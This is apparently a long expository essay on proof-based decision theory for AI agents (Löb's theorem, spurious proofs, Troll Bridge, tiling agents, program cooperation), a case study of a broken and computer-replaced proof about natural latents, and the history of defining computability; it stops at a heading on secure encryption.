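An updateless agent has to work out what would happen if its program produced a different output. One way to define this is by formal proof, where the agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I get this much utility" and takes the action with the best proved result. Because this definition is fully formal, theorems of logic apply to it directly. One of them, published by Martin Löb in 1955, makes the simplest version choose badly. The same theorem prevents such an agent from trusting a successor that reasons as it does, but also lets programs that read each other's code cooperate.

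### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code statements and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what PA proves. Write □φ for "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true". Löb showed that PA proves this formula only when it also proves φ. If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the formula is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore includes Kurt Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

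The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ that means "if PA proves ψ, then φ", or in symbols ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Suppose PA proves □φ → φ.

1. If ψ has a proof, then PA proves □ψ → φ, because that is what ψ means. PA also proves □ψ, because it can check the proof of ψ. Together these give a proof of φ, so □ψ → □φ.
2. Since □φ → φ, it follows that □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ.
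4. PA can check that proof too, so it proves □ψ, and step 2 then gives φ.

Curry's paradox has nearly the same derivation as Löb's theorem, with "true" in place of "provable". The sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. A letter to the editors of Inference notes that logicians accept Löb's result as a theorem but treat Curry's as a paradox.

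### Taking $5 instead of $10

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leaves it with more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant explain why the agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though it seems that no such proof could exist. The agent proves the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

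1. Suppose φ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.
4. So if φ has a proof, φ is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves φ.
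5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid. The claim that taking the $10 gives $0 is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and the agent never takes it because of the proof. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, first pointed out the danger of spurious proofs, and Vladimir Slepnev constructed a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. Checking validity is not enough, because a badly chosen program can supply a valid proof that makes the agent take the $5 instead of the $10. The fault can also arise by accident. If the payoff for taking the $10 depends on a long calculation, the ordinary proof that the $10 is better has to include that calculation, which makes it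 long. The spurious proof can leave the calculation out, so an agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one first.

Giving the agent some uncertainty does not necessarily help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still find a spurious proof about the 95% case. An agent that almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, may expect going right to be disastrous because a damaged agent would do other harmful things. It may then go left for that reason alone.

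In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein traces the fault to comparing actions. An agent that accepts any action it can prove will bring in at least $7 is safe, because its proof concerns the action it actually takes. An agent that abandons a fallback option only for something provably better can still go wrong. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can prove that taking it gives $1 and switch to the $5. The proved statement is then vacuously true, because the agent never takes the $10.

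### Searching from the best outcome down

Slepnev's repair, which researchers call modal UDT, changes the order of the search. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it looks for an action that provably leads to that outcome and takes the first one it finds. If there is none, it moves on to the next outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

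With the two bills, the agent first looks for an action that provably gives $10, and soon proves that taking the $10 does. It never checks whether some action gives $0. A spurious proof could now mislead it only by making a bad action look good, and Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* why this can't happen when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take the $5. Then PA also proves that if the agent takes the $5, it gets the best outcome, because the "if" part is provably false. The agent must therefore take either the $5, which would contradict the proof, or another action that provably gives the best outcome. So if PA proves only truths, either the agent gets the best outcome or it provably avoids no action.

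The chicken rule has a similar effect. It requires an agent to take an action immediately if it proves that it won't take that action. An agent with consistent logic can therefore never find such a proof, which prevents spurious proofs of this kind.

Modal UDT has to determine when no proof exists, which no program can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a practical method. They are more troubled that the algorithm can give the wrong answer when it analyses a different program. Suppose a program always outputs Low, and the outputs High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the result is worth 3. If the search checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the best output.

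For any problem in which the outcome provably depends only on the action, modal UDT gets the best available outcome if it is given a suitable set of true extra axioms. This is a weak guarantee, because those axioms can simply list which action leads to which outcome.

### An agent that can predict its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, more computing power can leave a proof-based agent worse off. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents two cases, one based on a model by Slepnev. In both, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone. The cases use PA and the stronger system ZFC, which can prove that everything PA proves is true.

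| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in PA | Takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box in the same case, so the agent proves that taking one box gives $1,000,000. It cannot prove that any action gives $1,001,000, so it takes one box.

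When the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) with no limit on their length, it can trace the predictor's whole calculation and find out what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes gives $1,001,000, and if it is empty, the agent proves that taking both gives $1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor proves this in advance, so it leaves the box empty.

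UDT's supporters wanted an agent that takes one box, so this is a failure by their own standard. A commenter partly defends the agent, suggesting that perhaps it should take both boxes because it cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent, but still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box gives $0 and doesn't prove that it gives $1,000,000.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes a problem aimed at the repairs themselves, and credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means that PA, the agent's logic, is inconsistent. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying off the bridge 0. The agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. Within PA, one can reason as follows:

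1. Suppose the agent crosses, and suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. The agent can always prove that staying off gives 0, so it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. It has then proved two different values for an action that it does take, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does give −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, crossing gives −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10.

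The agent finds this proof and stays off the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the decision to stay off, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't know that its logic is consistent.

In a probabilistic version, the agent's decision itself is wrong. A form of the chicken rule makes the agent cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. The agent would not cross even if the explosion had a utility of only -0.000001 and a safe crossing had a utility of 10.

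*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how spurious reasoning returns even in an agent that learns from experience, if it takes its probabilities from a logical inductor, the market of traders that no efficient strategy can exploit. A rich trader can make an action look bad by placing bets that count only if the agent takes it. The agent then avoids the action, which voids the bets, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same again. One attempted repair makes the agent occasionally take each action at random. In the version of Troll Bridge adapted to this repair, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. According to Demski, who omits the proof, an agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the Löbian argument and never choose to cross again.

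One commenter considers the agent sane because, if it crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replies that a chess player should work out what follows from a move without first assuming that only a lunatic would make it. Otherwise, the player might avoid a good move merely because avoiding it makes the move look insane.

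Nobody defends taking the $5, but it is less clear what Troll Bridge refutes. Demski compares it to the smoking lesion and prefers Troll Bridge of the two as a counterexample to evidential reasoning, since the agent treats its own action as evidence of a fault in itself. Rejecting the chicken rule would allow the much more common spurious proofs again. Demski also considers that the problem may be too hard to solve, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

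### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improvement in a 2013 draft. The announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that they studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which gives a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves its goal.

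Suppose this agent is deciding whether to build a successor with the same rule and the same proof system, S. It cannot predict what the successor will do, because it would build the successor to work out things it hasn't worked out itself. It knows only that the successor will take an action after proving in S that the action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent must get from "S proves that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal". That step has the form □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem S proves it only for statements that S already proves. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each action its successor might take achieves the goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

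An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An agent using PA+5 can trust a successor that uses PA+4, at least about claims that nothing bad will ever happen. If such a claim were false, a finite calculation would refute it, and PA+4, which PA+5 assumes is consistent, cannot prove a claim that a calculation refutes. But each generation is weaker than the last, and after five replacements the agent is left with PA. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried leaving the level unspecified, so that each agent must prove its plan works whatever finite level it starts from. Every generation can then use the same program, but they regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

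### The button that nobody presses

Another idea is an endless series of systems, S₁, S₂, S₃, ..., in which each fully trusts the next. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows a problem with this. A different agent is on duty each day, and the agent on day *n* uses Sₙ. The goal is for someone to press a button eventually, and each agent presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will. Because each system trusts the next, every agent can prove this, so the button is never pressed.

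1. Today's agent considers tomorrow's. Either tomorrow's agent will press the button, or it will have proved that a later agent will.
2. Today's agent trusts that proof, so in both cases somebody presses the button after today.
3. Today's agent has now proved that it can leave the button alone, and does so.
4. Every later agent reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

Every system in the series proves the false statement that a later agent will press the button, so a series of systems that prove only true statements cannot have this much trust in one another. A deadline removes the paradox, because the last agent before the deadline can't leave the button to a later one. Limiting trust to claims that nothing bad will ever happen also removes it, but an agent limited in this way can't rely on its successors to get something done eventually.

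### Self-trust with probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues proved a self-trust theorem for logical inductors. Write Pₙ(φ) for the probability of φ on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. Roughly, as *n* grows,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) is above *p*) is at least about *p*.

A logical inductor gives φ a probability of about 90% or more, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 90%. It treats its later belief as good evidence, which is weaker than assuming that whatever it comes to believe is true. Löb's theorem does not hold when probabilistic belief replaces proof, as Demski notes in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise for this kind of trust.

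The theorem holds only in the long run and concerns beliefs, not decisions. An agent might expect its later beliefs to be accurate and still want to stop its later self from acting on them, as happens in counterfactual mugging if the agent updates on the coin.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove tiling theorems about decisions, which give conditions under which an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would have no reason to rewrite itself. The proof is short for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that utility depends only on how the agent behaves. Any policy that includes a rewrite therefore has a counterpart in which the agent only pretends to rewrite itself and afterwards acts as the rewritten agent would. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewrite. Demski and colleagues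 find this result unsatisfying because an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it matters whether the agent can trust its future choices. The main theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that the agent knows it will keep following the theory, but not which actions it will choose. It also assumes that each rewrite changes only one response, that the agent expects its separate choices to fit together, and that it can value a future choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice was. The paper compares the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Lakatos's teacher recommended listing the conditions a proof needs, but here those conditions assume much of the trust that the theorem was meant to explain.

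Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction to make the assumptions more realistic. One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it would be unwise to follow whatever policy they favoured. Another is that an updateless agent has to weigh every situation it might be in, including every set of beliefs it might hold, but a full description of a logical inductor's beliefs on a given day is longer than any sentence it assigns a probability to that day. Eisenstat has proposed an extension that deals with the second problem. The rest was still conjecture when Demski and colleagues wrote.

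### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. Researchers had known since the 1980s that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. But two such programs defect against each other if their code differs at all, even if they work in the same way. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

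Barasz and colleagues consider a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B, so both programs cooperate. In symbols, □(A and B) → (A and B).
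3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both FairBots find proofs and cooperate, as Slepnev was the first to prove. Here, the self-fulfilling reasoning that made an agent take the $5 gives each player 2 instead of 1. As long as PA proves only truths, a FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems. An ordinary program can do the same if its limit on the length of proofs is large enough.

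FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and fix it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

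PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, since that would establish its own consistency, but PA+1 can. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and no opponent can exploit it. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a sense in which some program of this type is the best possible, but found obstacles to each natural definition they tried.

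Programs can also cooperate without Löb's theorem, by using a lemma due to James Payor:

If PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Andrew Critch interprets *x* as "the group cooperates" and □*x* → *x* as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if it provably cooperates, it cooperates. The lemma then says that a group whose members cooperate whenever the group is provably trustworthy will cooperate. The proof is short:

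1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true. So if *x* is provable, □*x* → *x* is provable too.
2. By assumption, *x* is true whenever □*x* → *x* is provable. So if *x* is provable, *x* is true, which means that □*x* → *x* holds.
3. PA has now proved □*x* → *x*, so by the assumption it proves *x*.

The proof of Payor's lemma needs no extra self-referential sentence such as ψ, unlike the proof of Löb's theorem. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski describes both results as conditions for belief. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner believes *x* if it trusts its own proofs about *x*, while by Payor's lemma it believes *x* if it can prove that such trust would make *x* true.

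The difference may matter for agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem fails for these agents, so they avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they also seemed unable to cooperate the way FairBot does. Demski proposed a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma to restore this kind of cooperation, and asked readers to check the mathematics because the result looked too good to be true.

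## Natural latents: a published proof broken and replaced

Demski was sensible to ask for checkers, because a published proof can contain an error. In August 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell published a proof about *natural latents*, a kind of concept that agents with different models of the world should be able to translate. Two readers worked through it for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw. A computer-checked proof of the same claim appeared a year later.

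### Translating between two models

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions and still have completely different internal structures. In practice, translation often works anyway. For example, babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings beforehand. Wentworth and Lorell wanted conditions that guarantee translation will work.

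Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whatever latent Bob uses. Her latent Λ must then meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither gives any further information about the other.
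- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The conditions are sufficient because Bob's latent also has to make X₁ and X₂ independent. Given Bob's latent, the value of Λ computed from X₁ is therefore independent of the value computed from X₂. But the two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they don't vary. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's latent Λ.

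The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must also be a function of X₂.

### The stochastic and the deterministic version

Few real cases meet these conditions exactly, so the definitions allow an error of up to ε bits. Write H(Λ | X₁) for the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁, and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) for the amount X₂ then adds. Both versions require I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε for mediation, but they differ on redundancy:

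- **Stochastic:** I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε. Either observation provides nearly all the information about Λ that the two provide together.
- **Deterministic:** H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Either observation nearly settles what Λ is.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. One batch provides about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the other adds only about half a bit. The bias is therefore an approximate stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because 1,000 flips leave the bias's later decimal places almost completely undetermined.

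Whether the coin mostly lands heads is much easier to recover, since the two batches give the same answer about 98% of the time. But this latent fails mediation. Even if we know the coin mostly lands heads, 700 heads in the first batch still means the second will probably have about 700 rather than 950. Rounding the bias to fewer digits makes it easier to recover but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

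In the stochastic version, a natural latent combined with an unrelated coin toss still meets the conditions, because neither observation gives any information about the toss. Alice's latent may therefore contain noise that Bob's does not, so the March 2025 version of *Natural Latents* had to assume that the agents' latents were related only through the observations. The deterministic version excludes such noise, so any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other. Introducing the rewritten *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that they had known the deterministic version was cleaner but had worried that it would be too narrow to apply to reality.

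### The bounty and the first proof

The narrower definition would lose almost nothing if, whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent existed, a deterministic one existed that was nearly as good. It is easy to show that a deterministic one exists when the errors are zero. The possible pairs of observations then fall into separate blocks, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The label of the block is a deterministic natural latent, and any other natural latent is that label plus noise.

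Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar holds for small errors, and on 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They would have accepted a deterministic latent with an error of 2ε or 3ε. The conjecture needed a limit on the error because a deterministic latent with a large enough error always exists.

Nobody claimed the money. Four months later they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". A reader's example helps to explain it. Room temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples, but neither reveals the exact temperature. The proof turns the temperature into a deterministic latent in three steps:

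1. Replace the real temperature with one drawn at random from those that fit the state of the mirror. This is called resampling.
2. Improve the new latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge all the values that give the same probabilities for the mirror. Here, that probably leaves "cold enough to fog" and "not cold enough".

After step 1, the mirror provides all the available information about the resampled temperature. The proof also requires the goose pimples to provide nearly all of it. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), published a day earlier, was meant to prove this as a lemma, with a new error of at most 9ε.

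Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty and expected the theorem to underlie nearly all their later work on natural latents. They planned to drop the stochastic version, and in September they released a rewrite of their paper that used the deterministic one.

### The flaw in the lemma

The argument for the lemma also had three steps. The first replaced Λ with a variable that equals Λ with small probability and is otherwise blank. This shrinks all the errors in proportion, so a bound that holds for tiny errors holds for all errors. The second replaced the usual measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, with a squared distance that is nearly the same when the distributions are close. The third used the fact that three distances laid end to end total at most three times the longest, and squaring this gives the factor of 9.

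Jeremy Gillen commented under the post that the first step felt like magic and made him suspicious. He and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but decided to study the proof and improve its bound instead. They found a flaw between the first two steps. The squared distance is a good approximation only if the *ratio* of the two probabilities is close to 1. Dividing 0.2 and 0.1 by a million makes the difference between them tiny, but one is still twice the other. If one probability is a million times the other, the approximation can miss more than five-sixths of an outcome's contribution to the error, however much both are shrunk.

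The lemma fails in a simple example, which is not Harwood and Gillen's. A camera always shows whether a building is on fire. An alarm rings in every fire, but false alarms are as common as fires. Let the latent be whether there is a fire, and *d* the probability of one.

- **Before resampling:** the alarm adds nothing for somebody watching the camera. For somebody who hears only the alarm, the camera adds one bit whenever it rings, which is 2*d* bits on average.
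- **After resampling from the alarm:** whenever the alarm rings, a coin toss decides whether the new latent is "fire". Sometimes it is "fire" while the camera shows nothing. For somebody watching the camera, this would be a huge surprise that only the alarm could have prepared them for.

If the chance of a fire is one in a million, resampling multiplies the error by about 5. The factor rises to about 10 at one in a trillion, which exceeds the limit of 9, and to about 20 at one in a trillion trillion. It grows without bound as the fire becomes less likely. The lemma assumed that every combination of events has a nonzero probability, and some combinations in this example are impossible, but giving those a tiny enough probability hardly changes the figures.

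The theorem still holds in the same example. "There is a fire" is already a good deterministic latent, because the camera shows whether it is true, the alarm leaves only 2*d* bits of uncertainty about it, and the camera and alarm are independent once it is known. In Lakatos's dialogue, the triangle in the middle of the network likewise refuted a step of Cauchy's proof without refuting Euler's formula for the cube.

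Numerical tests had seemed to support the lemma. Wentworth and Lorell's own search found no error above about 8ε, and they dismissed some apparent violations as rounding errors. Harwood and Gillen at first suspected rounding errors too, and one of them spent a day looking for a fault in the code. These suspicions were reasonable, since the violations involve extremely small probabilities. Harwood and Gillen switched to software that calculates to any desired precision, found a bug in that as well, and moved to another program. In their first counterexample, the ratio of the error to ε was above 10. With Lorell's help, they then showed that the ratio could grow without limit.

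### A conjecture again

The rest of the proof failed without the lemma, because the merging in step 3 depended on the resampling. Wentworth and Lorell considered measuring errors by their effect on predictions about the observations instead. This could have become monster-barring, but they wanted a reason for the new measure beyond its rescuing the lemma. Harwood and Gillen doubted that a change was necessary. In their searches, the error of the best deterministic latent had always been within a factor of two of the error of the best stochastic one.

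The definitions did not change. The translation theorem still holds, because it concerns deterministic latents and doesn't depend on the conjecture. But Wentworth and Lorell could no longer be sure that the deterministic version covered enough cases.

In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen reported their attempts at a repair in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They added up the three errors for each latent and found no case in which the deterministic total was more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. They came close to a proof for two yes-or-no observations, each equally likely to be yes or no.

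One of their plans used three crude latents that are always available: a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. They hoped to prove that whenever all three have large errors, every stochastic latent does too. A commenter refuted this with two strings of random bits that have the same first half but independent second halves. If each string has 2,000 bits, the shared half is a natural latent with no error, while each crude latent has an error of 1,000 bits. Harwood and Gillen had no other promising approach, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

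### The proof of August 2026

Lorell announced a replacement proof seven months later, on 11 August 2026, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. Lorell had worked with large language models for about a month to produce it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that, for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times that of any stochastic latent, where C is the same number in every case. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771.

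A computer check guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended theorem. One commenter raised this concern about Lorell's proof. Another had written a separate formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement, without using AI, and Lorell's proof turned out to establish that version too. The problem did arise in a later extension to more than two observations. The checked proof of that extension used a weaker redundancy condition than intended, in which all the observations but one must determine the latent. Its author noticed this and then extended the proof to cover the stronger condition as well.

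Other people, mostly working with AI models, soon lowered the constant to 698, 517, 96 and then below 7, with a Lean proof of each bound. Lorell had expected the true value to be about 1.84, in line with the earlier searches, but a computer proof using exact fractions and guaranteed ranges then showed that it is greater than 2. Numerical searches had therefore given misleading results twice, first by supporting a false lemma and then by making the constant look smaller than it is.

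For the coin, the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so a constant of 7 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 7 bits. But a latent that never varies, and so carries no information, has an error of only about 3.9 bits, the mutual information between the two batches. The guarantee becomes useful only for batches of more than about 75,000 flips. With the original constant of 1,771, the required number of flips would have more than a thousand digits.

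The new proof also gives less insight into why the theorem holds than the old one was supposed to. According to the 2025 argument, the result held because the best resampled latents behave like exact ones. Lorell did not give a plain-prose version of the 2026 proof and had not studied closely how it works. One commenter expected that only a proof with a nearly exact constant would reveal much about why the theorem holds.

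### What the equivalence shows

The theorem makes the choice between the two definitions less arbitrary. A deterministic natural latent is always a stochastic one, and the theorem adds that if a good stochastic latent exists, so does a fairly good deterministic one. This is useful in practice because the stochastic version is easier to test for in data, while the deterministic version gives the cleaner guarantee of translation.

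The equivalence holds only for the total error. One commenter wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent also had to be at least as good at mediation. Another commenter posted a counterexample by the AI model Claude Opus 5. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals the toss 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. It explains 1% of the connection between the toss and the report, with a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits. A constant latent explains none of the connection, so it is worse at mediation than the stochastic one. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the toss is revealed less often.

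Whether natural latents are the concepts that matter is a separate question. Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the broader hypothesis behind them, proposed by Wentworth, that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same abstractions. A common objection is that useful concepts depend on what an agent cares about. Pressure is useful to people because they deal with gases in bulk, but an agent that cared about the position of one particle might seem to need a different concept.

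The reply is that pressure, temperature and volume would still be natural for that agent. Unless very little time passes, they summarise nearly all the information in a gas's earlier state about its later state, so they are also what the agent needs to predict the particle's later position. This is a good answer for gases, where the finer details soon stop helping. It is less convincing for a concept such as justice, which may depend on human instincts and history as much as on the situations people apply it to. The redundancy condition also excludes any information found in only one of the observations, however much somebody cares about it. Both versions of the definition do this, so proving them nearly equivalent cannot answer the objection.

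Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, and for some divisions no good natural latent exists. Researchers are also exploring other definitions. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains a related theory by Sam Eisenstat that starts from compression, in which latents are useful because they shorten the joint description of many variables.

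## When repeated counterexamples have improved definitions in other fields

In the 1930s, logicians trying to define calculation found that their rival definitions were equivalent. Cryptographers strengthened their definition of secure encryption several times and largely settled on one version. Philosophers have been revising the definition of knowledge since 1963 without agreeing on a replacement.

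### Computability

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the problem of finding a method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic logical system is provable, which they called the main problem of mathematical logic. Someone who finds such a method only has to write it down, but proving that none exists requires first defining what counts as a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an "effective" method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper in a finite number of steps, without insight or ingenuity. Turning this description into a mathematical definition was difficult.

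An early candidate for a definition of the functions that can be calculated by rote was the class of primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923. One can calculate these by adding 1, combining simpler functions, and repeating a step a number of times that is fixed before the repetition starts. Addition repeats adding 1, multiplication repeats addition, exponentiation repeats multiplication, and the next operation repeats exponentiation. Applied to 3 and 3, these four operations give 6, 9, 27 and about 7.6 trillion. Each operation in the series is primitive recursive. But in 1928 Ackermann described a function that moves up the series as its input grows and eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. The definition was too narrow, since anyone with enough time and paper could calculate Ackermann's function by rote.

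A more general argument rules out many similar definitions. Suppose every function in a class always gives an answer, and a program can list the whole class as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function fₙ(*n*) + 1 is calculable, but it isn't on the list, because it differs from the *n*th function at input *n*. Adding it to the class produces a new list with the same defect. The definitions of the 1930s avoid this problem because they include procedures that may run forever. If the *n*th procedure never finishes on input *n*, there is no result to add 1 to, and no contradiction follows.

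By 1936, mathematicians had three definitions of a computable function. Kurt Gödel defined the general recursive functions by systems of equations. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, which computes by repeated substitution, and Alan Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that the first two definitions cover the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly those functions.

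The logician Robin Gandy later called this the "argument by confluence". If each definition had only reflected quirks of its own notation, the three would probably have disagreed about some function. Later definitions based on different ideas also gave the same class of functions. Gödel was impressed that the concept did not depend on the choice of formal system, whereas what is provable does. Georg Kreisel objected that equivalent definitions could all share a systematic error. This is logically correct, because proving that definitions agree with one another does not prove that they match the original idea.

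Church's definition alone did not convince Gödel, who in 1935 considered it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He seems to have changed his mind only after seeing Turing's analysis, which starts from a human clerk doing a calculation. Turing assumed that the clerk:

- uses a finite number of different symbols
- can see only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time
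- has a finite number of relevant states of mind
- changes at most one symbol in each elementary step, as determined by the visible symbols and the current state of mind.

Turing then argued that a machine can carry out any calculation that a clerk with these limits can. Anyone who rejects the definition therefore has to explain which limit a person working by rote could exceed. Gandy thought that Turing had passed too quickly from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional tape, and Gödel later objected that the mind keeps developing, so its states might increase without limit. However, a mind that develops new ideas is no longer following fixed instructions, so Gödel's objection is stronger against a theory of human thought than against a definition of rote calculation.

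Emil Post complained in 1936 that by calling the result a definition, Church had hidden a hypothesis that needed "continual verification". The hypothesis has held up well, since every function found to have an effective method of calculation has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine.

### Secure encryption

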